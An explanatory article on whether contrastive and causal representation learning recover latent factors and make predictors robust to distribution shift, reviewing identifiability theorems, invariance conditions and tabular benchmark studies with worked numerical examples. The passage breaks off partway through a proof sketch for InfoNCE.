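# Contrastive methods for causal representation learning and whether they improve robustness and generalisation

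## Contrastive learning, causal factors and distribution shift

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on pairs of unlabelled inputs. Some pairs are related, such as two crops of one photograph, and some are not. Training adjusts the network until related inputs produce similar outputs and unrelated inputs produce dissimilar ones. These outputs form a representation of the input, which engineers then reuse for tasks such as classification. The neighbouring field of causal representation learning is more ambitious. It tries to take raw data, such as pixels, and recover the variables that would appear in a causal account of how the data arose.

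A group of theorems connects the two fields by showing that contrastive training can recover hidden variables under stated assumptions. The theorems do not prove that a predictor built on the recovered variables will stay accurate when the data change, as they do when a wildlife classifier moves to a new forest, though many researchers hope it will.

### Latent factors, mixing function, encoder

A few quantities determine what a photograph of a cow on grass looks like: the kind of animal, its pose and position, the ground under it and the colour of the light. These are latent factors, hidden variables that helped to generate the observation, and they can be written as a vector $z$. Optics and the camera turn them into pixels, $x = g(z)$, where $g$ is an unknown function called the mixing function. It combines the factors, so a single green pixel depends on the ground, the light and the cow's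 position.

The encoder $f$ is the trained network that maps the photograph to a representation $f(x)$. Chaining the two functions gives $h = f \circ g$, a map from the true factors to the learned coordinates. Most of the theory concerns the form that $h$ must take, although nobody can compute $h$ for real photographs because their true $z$ is unknown. The theory usually assumes that $g$ is invertible, so that no two settings of the factors give the same picture. This assumption fails if, for example, a barn hides a cow, because the cow's factors can then change without changing the picture.

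To classify animals, engineers often freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier, called a linear head, on its output $f(x)$.

### The InfoNCE loss

A positive pair consists of two related observations, and a negative pair consists of two observations drawn independently. For still images, positive pairs usually come from augmentation, which transforms one photograph to make a second view of it. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) lists random crops, flips, blurring and colour distortion among the common augmentations.

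InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, is a cross-entropy for picking out the positive partner from among negatives. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{a_0/\tau}}{\sum_{i=0}^{M}e^{a_i/\tau}}\right],\qquad a_0=f(x)^\top f(\tilde x),\qquad a_i=f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)\ \text{ for } i\ge 1$$

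Here $x$ is a photograph, $\tilde x$ is its positive partner, and $x_1^-,\dots,x_M^-$ are $M$ negatives. The representations have length one, so each dot product is a similarity between −1 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ is positive.

Suppose the cow photograph has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2 with three negatives, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2, 0 and −0.4. The exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22, 1.00 and 0.67, which sum to 8.94. The partner's share of this sum is 6.05/8.94, or 0.68, and the loss is −log 0.68, about 0.39. If the encoder gave all four candidates the same similarity, the partner's share would be one quarter and the loss about 1.39.

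The temperature determines how much the most similar negatives dominate. At a temperature of 0.5, the negative with similarity 0.1 accounts for 42% of the negatives' combined weight in the denominator. At 0.1, it accounts for 71%, and the loss for the same four similarities falls to about 0.0005, so this example would hardly change the network further.

Without negatives, an encoder could make every positive pair perfectly similar by mapping every photograph to the same point, which would make its output useless. Under InfoNCE, the loss of such an encoder stays at chance level. Wang and Isola showed that as the number of negatives grows, the InfoNCE loss approaches the sum of an alignment term, which pulls positive pairs together, and a uniformity term, which spreads the representations out. Zimmermann and colleagues build on this result.

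The formula doesn't refer to cows or grass, so the pairs alone determine which factors training encourages the encoder to keep. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use "content" for the latent factors that stay the same across a positive pair and "style" for those that may change. Two crops of the cow photograph will often both contain grass, and then the ground is content, like the cow, regardless of what the engineer intended.

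### Causal models, interventions and shift

People carrying open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, yet closing the umbrellas will not stop it. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use this example to separate prediction from causation. Their formal tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and noise:

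$$X_i := m_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

$\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents" in a graph without cycles), $U_i$ for independent noise, and $m_i$ for the mechanism. A small model of the cow photograph might have three such equations:

$$\text{animal} := U_1, \qquad \text{ground} := m(\text{animal}, U_2), \qquad \text{light} := U_3$$

In the middle equation, the ground depends on the animal because farmers keep cows on pasture. The mixing function then renders all three variables as pixels. Animal and ground are therefore statistically dependent, which matters because only some recovery theorems allow dependent factors.

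An intervention changes how one variable is generated and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A hard intervention fixes the variable to a constant, for example by putting sand under every animal. A soft intervention changes the function or noise that generates the variable, for example by photographing the animals on a coast, where a different rule links animal and ground.

The second case is also a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data on which someone uses the model. Schölkopf and colleagues treat every such difference as a change in at least one causal mechanism. Their example uses the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. The distribution of altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but the physics that makes high places cold is nearly the same, so $P(\text{temperature} \mid \text{altitude})$ carries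 over. If the same data are instead factored into $P(\text{temperature})$ and $P(\text{altitude} \mid \text{temperature})$, both parts change. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal mechanisms. Some shifts may fit it poorly, such as the change from summer to winter in a wood, where a camera records different light, ground and animals.

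In the cow example, grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training through a relation that can change at test time. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed that recognition systems handled cows on alpine pasture correctly but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. It also introduced a dataset from twenty wildlife cameras, on which systems trained on images from a handful of sites generalised poorly to new sites. A claim of robustness has to be about out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a distribution other than the training one.

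### Identifiability and its grades

Before asking whether an encoder has found the latent factors, one should ask whether the data determine them. Statisticians call this property identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable when two different parameter values never produce the same distribution of observations. In their example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so even a million tosses would reveal only that ratio, not the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

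The strict definition is too demanding for representations, because no unlabelled dataset could reveal that ground cover "belongs" in coordinate 3. The workable version requires recovering the factors only up to a class $\mathcal{G}$ of harmless transformations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition as $f \circ g = h$ for some $h$ in $\mathcal{G}$. An identifiability theorem for a contrastive method states that any encoder minimising the loss satisfies it. The grades of identifiability differ in which transformations $\mathcal{G}$ includes.

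| Grade | Permitted form of $h$ | For the cow photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Up to permutation and rescaling | $h(z)=PDz$, with $P$ a reordering and $D$ a diagonal matrix of non-zero scales | One coordinate tracks the ground, another the light |
| Elementwise nonlinear | A reordering, then a separate invertible function for each factor | One coordinate tracks the light on a stretched or bent scale |
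| Up to a linear map | $h(z)=Az+b$, with $A$ invertible | Every coordinate may blend ground, light and animal, but a matrix can undo the blend |
| Block-identified | $\hat c = h(c)$, with $h$ invertible on the content block $c$ | A group of coordinates holds all the content and is a function of nothing else; factors inside the group may blend nonlinearly |

The last row is the definition by von Kügelgen and colleagues; the others follow Joshi and colleagues.

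The grade of recovery needed depends on the use. Recovery up to a linear map is enough in principle for a linear head, since any weighted sum of the true factors is also a weighted sum of the blended coordinates, plus a constant. Deleting the ground factor is harder. If the factors are recovered up to permutation and rescaling, one coordinate can be dropped, but if they are linearly blended, further information is needed to find the right direction. If a content block contains both animal and ground, there may not even be a linear direction for the ground.

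### Why independent samples are not enough

Suppose we have a very large set of photographs, each drawn independently from the same distribution, with no pairs, labels or dates. The true factors are not identifiable if the mixing function is nonlinear and otherwise arbitrary, even when the factors are independent of each other.

The oldest version of the problem arises with just two independent standard Gaussian factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The variables $z_1'=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2'=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second mixing function that undoes this transformation and then applies $g$ will produce exactly the same photographs with the same frequencies. So "position" and "light" explain the data no better than two equally weighted combinations of them. If the mixing is linear and the factors are non-Gaussian, however, independent component analysis (ICA)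 recovers the factors up to order and scale.

This no longer works when the mixing is nonlinear. The argument goes back to a construction by Darmois in the early 1950s, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended in 1999. If we observe two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, we can replace $x_2$ by its percentile among cases with the same $x_1$. For example, if $x_1$ is a child's age and $x_2$ is the child's height, the new variable is the height percentile for that age, and knowing it tells you nothing about the age. The percentile is therefore independent of $x_1$, and the two together qualify as a set of "independent factors". But we could first have replaced $x_1$ by almost any other function of the two variables and then followed the same procedure, so there are infinitely many such sets. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that one can transform each variable to match the distribution of a true factor exactly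 without having recovered that factor. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) concludes that this model is "never identifiable".

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) criticised a popular research programme on the same grounds. A representation is "disentangled" if changing one true factor changes one learned coordinate. They proved that, for any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. If an algorithm finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled for one set of factors, the same representation is completely entangled for a second set that is equally consistent with the photographs, and the algorithm has no data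 with which to choose between them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a practical consequence for labelling coordinates. Where one solution has a speech coordinate and a music coordinate, another equally good one can blend speech and music across several coordinates.

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The results were about as bad as the theorem suggests. Random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good runs without ground-truth labels.

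### What pairs and environments add

Collecting data with more structure can resolve this ambiguity. Suppose the photographs in the example with two Gaussian factors come from two farms. On the first farm, both factors have variance 1. On the second, $z_1$ has variance 4 and $z_2$ still has variance 1. The true factors are independent on both farms. The rotated factors are independent on the first, but on the second their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Requiring independence on both farms therefore rules out the rotated description.

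A family of results builds on this idea, using an observed auxiliary variable $u$, such as a time index, a farm or an experimental condition, as the extra information. The factors must be independent of each other given $u$, and their distributions must vary enough with $u$. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the simplest proof, which subtracts the log-density of the data in a reference environment from the log-density in each other environment. The term describing how the mixing function stretches space is the same in every environment, so it cancels, leaving linear equations in functions of the single factors. Solving them requires more environments than factors, with sufficiently varied distributions.

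The estimation method can itself be contrastive. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, train a classifier to distinguish true pairs of observation and auxiliary variable from pairs with a randomised auxiliary variable. A photograph with its own farm label acts as a positive pair, and a photograph with a random label acts as a negative pair.

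Paired views supply a different constraint. If the same cow is photographed on grass and then on sand, a coordinate that blends cow and ground will generally differ between the two pictures, while a coordinate that depends only on the cow will not. Requiring agreement across many such pairs excludes blends of content with style. It cannot separate the cow's species from its pose if both stay fixed in every pair, so results of this kind guarantee recovery of the content factors only as a block. Under stronger assumptions about how the members of a pair differ, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that InfoNCE recovers all the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a common scale.

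In each case, a person supplies the missing information, either by sorting the photographs by farm or by deciding that a colour change leaves a picture's meaning intact. Von Kügelgen and colleagues grant that hand-designed augmentations arguably amount to weak supervision. If the person is wrong about what a change leaves intact, the method will recover the wrong block of latent variables.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

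Schölkopf and colleagues describe causal representation learning as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations, and they hope for a good deal from it. Since a shift changes only some mechanisms, a system that represents the mechanisms separately should need to adapt only a few modules in a new environment, and should need fewer examples to do so. Applied to contrastive learning, this hope is a chain of three claims:

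1. Recovery: the loss recovers the latent factors, up to a stated grade.
2. Causality: the recovered factors are the causal ones.
3. Robustness: a predictor built on them stays accurate under distribution shift.

The evidence that contrastive learning can recover the true factors comes from theorems and from experiments on synthetic data, where those factors are known. The theorems assume ideal conditions. The theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues applies to an exact minimiser of the loss, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, when positive pairs follow an assumed distribution. They consider real data unlikely to match that distribution exactly, but in their experiments contrastive learning still recovered the factors despite severe mismatches.

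Recovering the latent variables does not establish the causal relations between them. An encoder could recover altitude and temperature perfectly from satellite images without showing which one affects the other. For two standardised Gaussian variables with a linear relation, the regression fits equally well in each direction. Determining the direction requires interventions, data from several environments or further assumptions about the noise. The appropriate set of variables also depends on the task, so it cannot be determined from the representation alone. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities (ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage), which two physical laws reduce to two degrees of freedom. The circuit can be described correctly using all four quantities or only temperature and current.

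Robustness is the claim that users care about, and it can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose an encoder has one clean coordinate each for the animal's shape, the ground and the light, and a correct causal graph over them. If a linear head is trained on farm photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass, it will put weight on the ground coordinate unless shape alone settles the label, because the ground helps on the training data. It will then do worse on beach photographs. Recovering the factors well even makes the spurious feature easier to use. Someone still has to specify which factors the head should ignore, and ignoring the right ones is not always enough, since a shift can also change the mechanism that links the causes to the label.

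An encoder might also be robust without recovering all the factors. One that discards the ground and scrambles everything else would fail a test of full recovery but might still do well on the beach. Locatello and colleagues also found little direct evidence that recovered factors help with later tasks. Across their models, higher disentanglement scores did not seem to reduce the number of labelled examples that a later task needed. They measured sample efficiency rather than accuracy under shift, so the result does not refute the robustness claim, but it is a reason not to infer robustness from a recovery score.

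## Deciding which features should survive the shift

*Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) notes in a footnote that, for any predictor, an adversary can construct a domain (a data distribution) in which that predictor does poorly. Anyone who wants a robust system therefore has to specify what may change between training and use before asking which features will stay reliable.

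### Shifts as interventions on a causal model

A causal model gives a precise way to state which features should survive the shift. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shift set" for the variables whose mechanisms differ between the training and target data. It marks the set on the causal graph by adding one node with an arrow to each of these variables.

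In the model of the cow photographs, the arrow could point to any of the three variables. If the only change is that the new farm keeps more cows, the arrow points to the animal. Cows become more frequent, but a photograph of a cow looks much as it did before. If the new site is a beach, the arrow points to the ground, which stops being good evidence about the animal. If the new site is a gloomy valley, the arrow points to the light. The light has no connection with the animal in this model, so a classifier loses nothing by ignoring it.

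When the shift changes the mechanism that produces the label, even true causes become unreliable predictors. For example, smaller classes may improve results in Tennessee but do much less in California, a case that Nastl and Hardt (2024) take from social science in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*

Reliable features need not be causes, either. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms, when the target population has a different range of skin tones. They assume that this difference changes how one group of symptoms arises. If the other group arises as before, a predictor that uses it together with the causes is as stable as one that uses the causes alone, and it draws on more information. If that group has shifted too, only the causes are safe to use. Telling which case holds requires some knowledge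 of the target population or labelled examples from it, because data from the original population can't distinguish the two cases, however much there is.

### Three invariance conditions

Many training methods look for a representation that is invariant across environments, such as farms or hospitals, but they differ in what they require to stay the same. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, attribute this difference to causal structure. In their setting, hidden spurious factors affect the input but not the label, as the lighting in a clinic affects a photograph of a patient's retina. An unobserved common cause links these factors to the label, and only the distribution of that cause differs between environments. Wang and Veitch prove that exactly three families of causal graph fit this description. In each family, the part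 of the input that the spurious factors don't affect satisfies a different invariance condition.

Below, $E$ is the environment, $Y$ the label and $f(X)$ the representation. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar $\mid$ means "given".

| Structure | Example from Wang and Veitch | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the features | Eye disease, from retinal photographs taken in different clinics | $f(X) \perp E \mid Y$ |
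| Confounded descendant: the stable features are the label's causes | Disease, from medical tests in different hospitals | $Y \perp E \mid f(X)$ |
| Confounded outcome: a hidden variable also affects the label directly | Whether readers find a review helpful, for books and for electronics | $f(X) \perp E$ |

These conditions can conflict. Suppose a cow detector correctly classifies 80% of cows and 80% of other animals on every farm. Cows make up 80% of the photographs from one farm and 20% from another. Given the label, the detector behaves identically on both farms, so it meets the anti-causal condition. But when it reports a cow, it is right 94% of the time on the first farm (0.64/0.68) and 50% of the time on the second (0.16/0.32), which violates $Y \perp E \mid f(X)$. It also reports a cow in 68% of the photographs from the first farm and 32% from the second, which violates $f(X) \perp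 E$. If the detector's output is the only input, a representation can meet $f(X) \perp E$ only by being unrelated to that output, which discards all the predictive signal from a sound feature.

The reverse mistake does as much harm. Suppose the feature is heavy sun exposure, which causes the disease, and the numbers are the same as before. The disease strikes 80% of heavily exposed people and 20% of the others, and heavy exposure affects 80% of people in one hospital and 20% in the other. The risk at a given exposure is now the same in both hospitals. But among the sick, 94% had heavy exposure in one hospital and 50% in the other, so enforcing the anti-causal condition would discard the feature that causes the disease.

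Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, make this argument in general terms and try to spare the engineer the choice. Their method trains an encoder and a classifier on labelled data from several known environments. It uses a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence to score how badly the representation violates each of the three conditions, and mainly penalises the smallest violation. They reason that a representation can meet the right condition and still predict well, whereas meeting a wrong one means discarding predictive information. The method uses no positive or negative pairs, so it is not contrastive.

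On synthetic data with 5,000 samples, it identified the true structure in at least 95% of runs. The evidence on images is weaker. Behnam and Wang used a two-class version of Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit agrees with its label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. Their method reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training on the pooled data, but random guessing would score 50%. A rival method designed to enforce the correct condition for this dataset scored 10.3%, about what colour alone would give, so knowing the right condition does not ensure that training will achieve it.

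The gains over ordinary training were 2.1 to 4.4 points on three standard image benchmarks. For these runs, Behnam and Wang froze the pretrained network and chose the penalty strength by accuracy on the test domain, which a real user could not do. When they fine-tuned the whole network on one split of the PACS benchmark, the advantage disappeared (95.0% against 95.1%). Their statistical test also rejected all three conditions on every PACS split.

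Wang and Veitch have a result closer to contrastive learning. Suppose a set of transformations changes only the spurious factors and covers every value those factors can take. If training minimises the prediction loss while forcing an image and its transformed version to have the same representation, it finds the best predictor among those that the spurious factors cannot affect. This holds for all three causal structures. The alignment part of a contrastive loss also pushes the representations of two views to be equal. The assumption about the transformations is hard to meet, because changing a bird's colour may change its species, and few engineers could list every kind of lighting and camera wear in a clinic.

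### An object and a background

Keeping only the invariant features can do more harm than good, even when they are correctly identified. Suppose an encoder has perfectly recovered two features, the object and the background. The object agrees with the label 80% of the time, in training and everywhere else. The background agrees with the label 95% of the time in training. The features are independent given the label, and the two classes are equally common.

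When both features indicate the same class, the classifier predicts that class. When they disagree, either the background is right and the object wrong, which has probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, or the object is right and the background wrong, which has probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The background is therefore right in 0.19/0.23, or 83%, of disagreements. The best classifier on both features always predicts the class that the background indicates, whatever the object indicates, and its training accuracy is 95%.

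If the background's agreement with the label falls to 10% at a new site, so does the classifier's accuracy, while a classifier that used only the object would still score 80%. Recovering both factors perfectly did not prevent this, and in experiments, linear heads rely on spurious features in the same way.

Now suppose the agreement falls only to 85%. The background still predicts the label better than the object does, because the break-even point is 80%. Dropping the spurious feature lowers accuracy by 15 points if nothing changes and by 5 points under this mild shift. Training methods that remove a spurious feature are therefore worth using only if the engineer expects shifts beyond the break-even point.

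A system may receive photographs from both kinds of site. If a share $p$ of the new photographs comes from places where the agreement is 10%, and the rest from places like the training sites, the classifier that uses the background has an accuracy of $0.95 - 0.85p$. The object is the better choice when $p$ exceeds about 18%. Someone who cares about accuracy at the worst site rather than on average would drop the background for any $p$ above zero.

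Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, found a similar trade-off in a trained network. Their synthetic data are points arranged in the shape of a windmill. A binary factor $A$ determines which blade a point lies on, and a second factor $B$ determines its distance from the centre. Normally $B$ is a copy of $A$, but a hard intervention replaces $B$ with a coin toss. The boundary between the blades is complicated, so $A$ is easier to predict from distance than from the blade.

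The researchers trained on 39,600 ordinary samples and 400 interventional ones. The network predicted $A$ with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data but only 58.56% under the intervention, slightly below the roughly 60% it would get by always guessing the more common value. When they gave the interventional samples as much weight as the ordinary ones, accuracy under intervention rose to 68.65% and ordinary accuracy fell to 93.24%. Unlike the object feature in the worked example, the windmill data contain enough information to predict $A$ perfectly in both settings, so the drop in ordinary accuracy came from what the network had learned, and better training could reduce it.

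### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt ran the largest test of whether real shifts tend to pass the break-even point. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has natural domains, such as regions of the United States, schools or types of health insurance, and they held some domains out for testing. The columns in a table are already named variables, so nobody has to recover latent factors first, and the test isolates the step from causal features to robustness.

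Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns by their relation to the label, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. For diabetes, they counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. A wider "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change because of a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure and high cholesterol as anti-causal, meaning effects of the disease. They then trained about 42,000 models, from boosted trees to neural networks, on the different feature sets, and selected them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They trained another 460,000 models for robustness checks.

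In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every available feature had the best accuracy, up to error bars, in both the training domains and the new ones. The arguably causal set likewise beat the strictly causal one in all 16. Nastl and Hardt also measured how much accuracy dropped from the training domains to the new ones, since a causal predictor might be less accurate but steadier. The drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop in only one task, hospital mortality, and only because the model predicted the majority label.

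Part of this result reflects how little information the causal sets contained. The diabetes set had 4 of 25 features, and the sets for two intensive-care tasks had 5 of 7,491. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the majority label. The arguably causal set is a fairer comparison, and in 15 tasks models trained on it had a drop in accuracy indistinguishable from that of models trained on all features. So the study gives strong evidence against keeping only a few features that are certain to be causes, but weaker evidence against a broader causal selection.

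Other attempts to make the causal approach work also failed. Nastl and Hardt tried five training methods with causal motivations, including invariant risk minimization, which seeks a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, none beat standard models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that infer causes from data rarely found any, and one classified the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment. Adding anti-causal features to the causal sets improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such features, even though these features alone did no better than a constant guess in the training domains.

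Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. Subsets significantly outperformed the full set in only one task, predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. The successful subsets all lacked the column for the skill that the question tests. The skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, but its distribution differs greatly between schools.

### Why the causal features lost

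Nastl and Hardt do not think their findings contradict the theory. The standard guarantee for causal predictors concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. It assumes that the data include every direct cause of the label and that the label's mechanism never changes. In their simulations, causal features performed better only when a strong shift affected the anti-causal features alone.

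They also suggest that all features may do well because the domains are reweightings of one another, in which case the best classifier in one domain is the best in all. This holds only if the weights depend on the features alone. In the object-and-background example, the probability of the label given both features changes between domains, so the best classifier changes too.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) dispute Nastl and Hardt's classification of features as causal or non-causal. They took the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and full predictors and examined how far each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. The relation changed most for many of the "causal" features, including race and place of birth as predictors of income, and hardly changed for many non-causal ones. They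 conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified those features or missed hidden common causes, and that the study shows failed assumptions more than a failure of causal prediction. They may be right, but practitioners would have to choose features using the same literature and would face the same doubts.

Their own simulation generates an outcome as $y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature and $r$ contains the non-causal ones. When $s = 1$ in both training and test data, the model with all features performs better. When $s$ changes to −1 at test time, the model with only $x$ performs better. However, if the formula is read as a structural equation, $r$ is also a cause of $y$. The simulation therefore shows the danger of relying on relations that reverse, whether or not they are causal.

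*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation based on hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the features and the label. A state's economic policy, for example, may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policy differs between states, the relation between income and food stamps can differ too, even if income is a true cause. Extra columns then help because they carry some information about the missing variable. Nastl and Hardt's results fit this account. In their task on public health insurance, removing the state or the survey year, which both reflect economic conditions, reduced accuracy in the new domain.

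Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight of the datasets. With boosted trees, average OOD accuracy was 69.92% for causal features, 76.72% for arguably causal features and 77.00% for all features, so nearly all of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones. With three of the other four training methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set. Their direct measurements of the shifts are harder to trust. They estimated how much information the environment adds about the label once the features are known, and reported values of roughly 2 on seven of the eight datasets, but this quantity cannot exceed one bit for a binary label.

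*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) argues that a dataset is a useful test of causal representations only if its spurious correlations reverse, or become sufficiently weak, outside the training distribution. This is the same break-even point as before. If the background's agreement with the label falls only from 95% to 85%, a method that correctly isolates the object will score lower than one that uses the background.

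Causal knowledge does better in later tests, mostly in a supporting role. *CAFE* (2026) constructs new features from existing columns, using an approximate causal structure as a soft preference in the search. On census data, its models retained 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a competing method that relies on correlations did worse than the unprocessed columns. However, retained performance is a generous measure, because a model that always predicts the majority label may retain nearly all of its performance. In critical care, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports high accuracy for a model restricted to causal inputs, trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on older ones.

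The case for causal reasoning is clearest when someone can foresee that a correlation will reverse. Nastl and Hardt describe a model meant to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records would rate them as low-risk, and sending them home would remove the treatment that had protected them. Using the model as intended is the intervention, and a doctor could predict its effect without any data from the new setting.

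When the size of the shift can't be predicted, a few labelled examples from the target may be enough to choose the features. Kostin and colleagues analyse this for linear regression, given a list of candidate feature sets that reflects partial causal knowledge. Larger shifts in the mechanisms make the candidates differ more in target error, so the best one is easier to identify. When the differences are small relative to log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of labelled target samples, no algorithm can reliably exploit the list.

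The cow photographs have a similar asymmetry. If the background's agreement has fallen to 10%, a handful of labelled photographs from the new site are enough to show that the object is the better feature. If it has fallen only to 85%, the background is still better by five points, but it takes about 460 labelled photographs for that lead to be twice its standard error.

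## Recovering every latent factor with InfoNCE

Under the right assumptions, a contrastive loss recovers all the latent factors, including those an engineer would later like to ignore. The proofs all rely on the fact that the best possible classifier for separating related from unrelated data has to compute a ratio of probability densities, and that ratio can reveal the factors.

### Time-contrastive learning

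Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, developed this idea for time series. Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a long recording into segments and trains a network to predict which segment each data point came from. The last hidden layer gives the representation $f(x)$, and a linear classifier on top of it makes the prediction. With unlimited data and equally long segments, the classifier's score for segment $t$ relative to the first segment becomes

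$$w_t^\top f(x) + b_t = \log p_t(x) - \log p_1(x)$$

where $p_t$ is the density of the observations in segment $t$. The effect of the mixing function cancels, as it does between environments, and only the densities of the factors remain.

In a simple example, two independent Gaussian factors, position and light, both have variance 1 in the first segment. The variance of light rises to 4 only in the second segment, and the variance of position rises to 4 only in the third. The right-hand side is then $0.375\,z_{\text{light}}^2 - \log 2$ for the second segment and $0.375\,z_{\text{position}}^2 - \log 2$ for the third. A linear classifier can produce both scores only if the two squared factors are linear functions of $f(x)$. If both variances had always risen together by the same amount, the sum of the squared factors would have been enough, and training would not have required the network to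 separate them.

Hyvärinen and Morioka prove the general version, with segments in place of farms, under the conditions that apply to several environments. The representation then equals a fixed function of each factor (the square, in the example), up to a linear map that ordinary linear ICA can remove.

In simulations with 20 factors, the method recovered the factors reasonably well through a nonlinear mixing function, while three older methods failed. Recovery became harder as the mixing network gained layers. The researchers also trained the method's own network on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. They then used its output to classify whether volunteers in other sessions were receiving sounds, images, touches or no stimulus, and this worked better than the baseline methods. Because nobody knows the true sources of a brain recording, this test shows that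 the representation was useful but not that it recovered those sources.

A later method by Hyvärinen and colleagues extends the argument beyond time. It learns to distinguish true pairs of observation and auxiliary variable from shuffled ones. The auxiliary variable can be the previous frame of a video, a soundtrack or a class label. If it takes $2n+1$ sufficiently different values for $n$ factors, the method recovers each factor up to its own invertible function, with no linear mixing left between factors. The linear mixing remains if the factors' distributions change too simply, for example if they are Gaussian and only their variances change.

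### The theorem for InfoNCE

InfoNCE needs no time stamps, because each photograph's partner plays the part of the correct label. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, give a proof of what the best possible similarity function looks like, a result that Matthes and colleagues had proved in 2023:

$$\text{similarity}(x,\tilde x) = c(x) + \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(\tilde x\mid x)}{p_{\text{neg}}(\tilde x\mid x)}$$

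Here $p_{\text{pos}}$ is the density of the partners of $x$, $p_{\text{neg}}$ is the density of the negatives, and $c(x)$ can be any function of $x$ alone. The mixing function cancels again. Recovering the factors from this formula requires assumptions about how the positive and negative pairs arise.

Zimmermann and colleagues assume that the latent vectors lie on a unit sphere and are uniformly distributed over it. Given $z$, its partner $\tilde z$ follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve wrapped onto the sphere:

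$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}$$

A larger concentration $\kappa$ keeps partners closer together. For the cow photographs, this distribution of partners would mean that every factor changes between the two views, all by similar amounts, and that small changes are more common than large ones. The uniform distribution also rules out any correlation between animal and ground, although in the causal model of these photographs the animal affects the ground.

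The proof has three steps. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the sum over negatives in the InfoNCE denominator approaches $M$ times an average over the sphere. After subtracting $\log M$ and adding the logarithm of the sphere's area, the loss tends to

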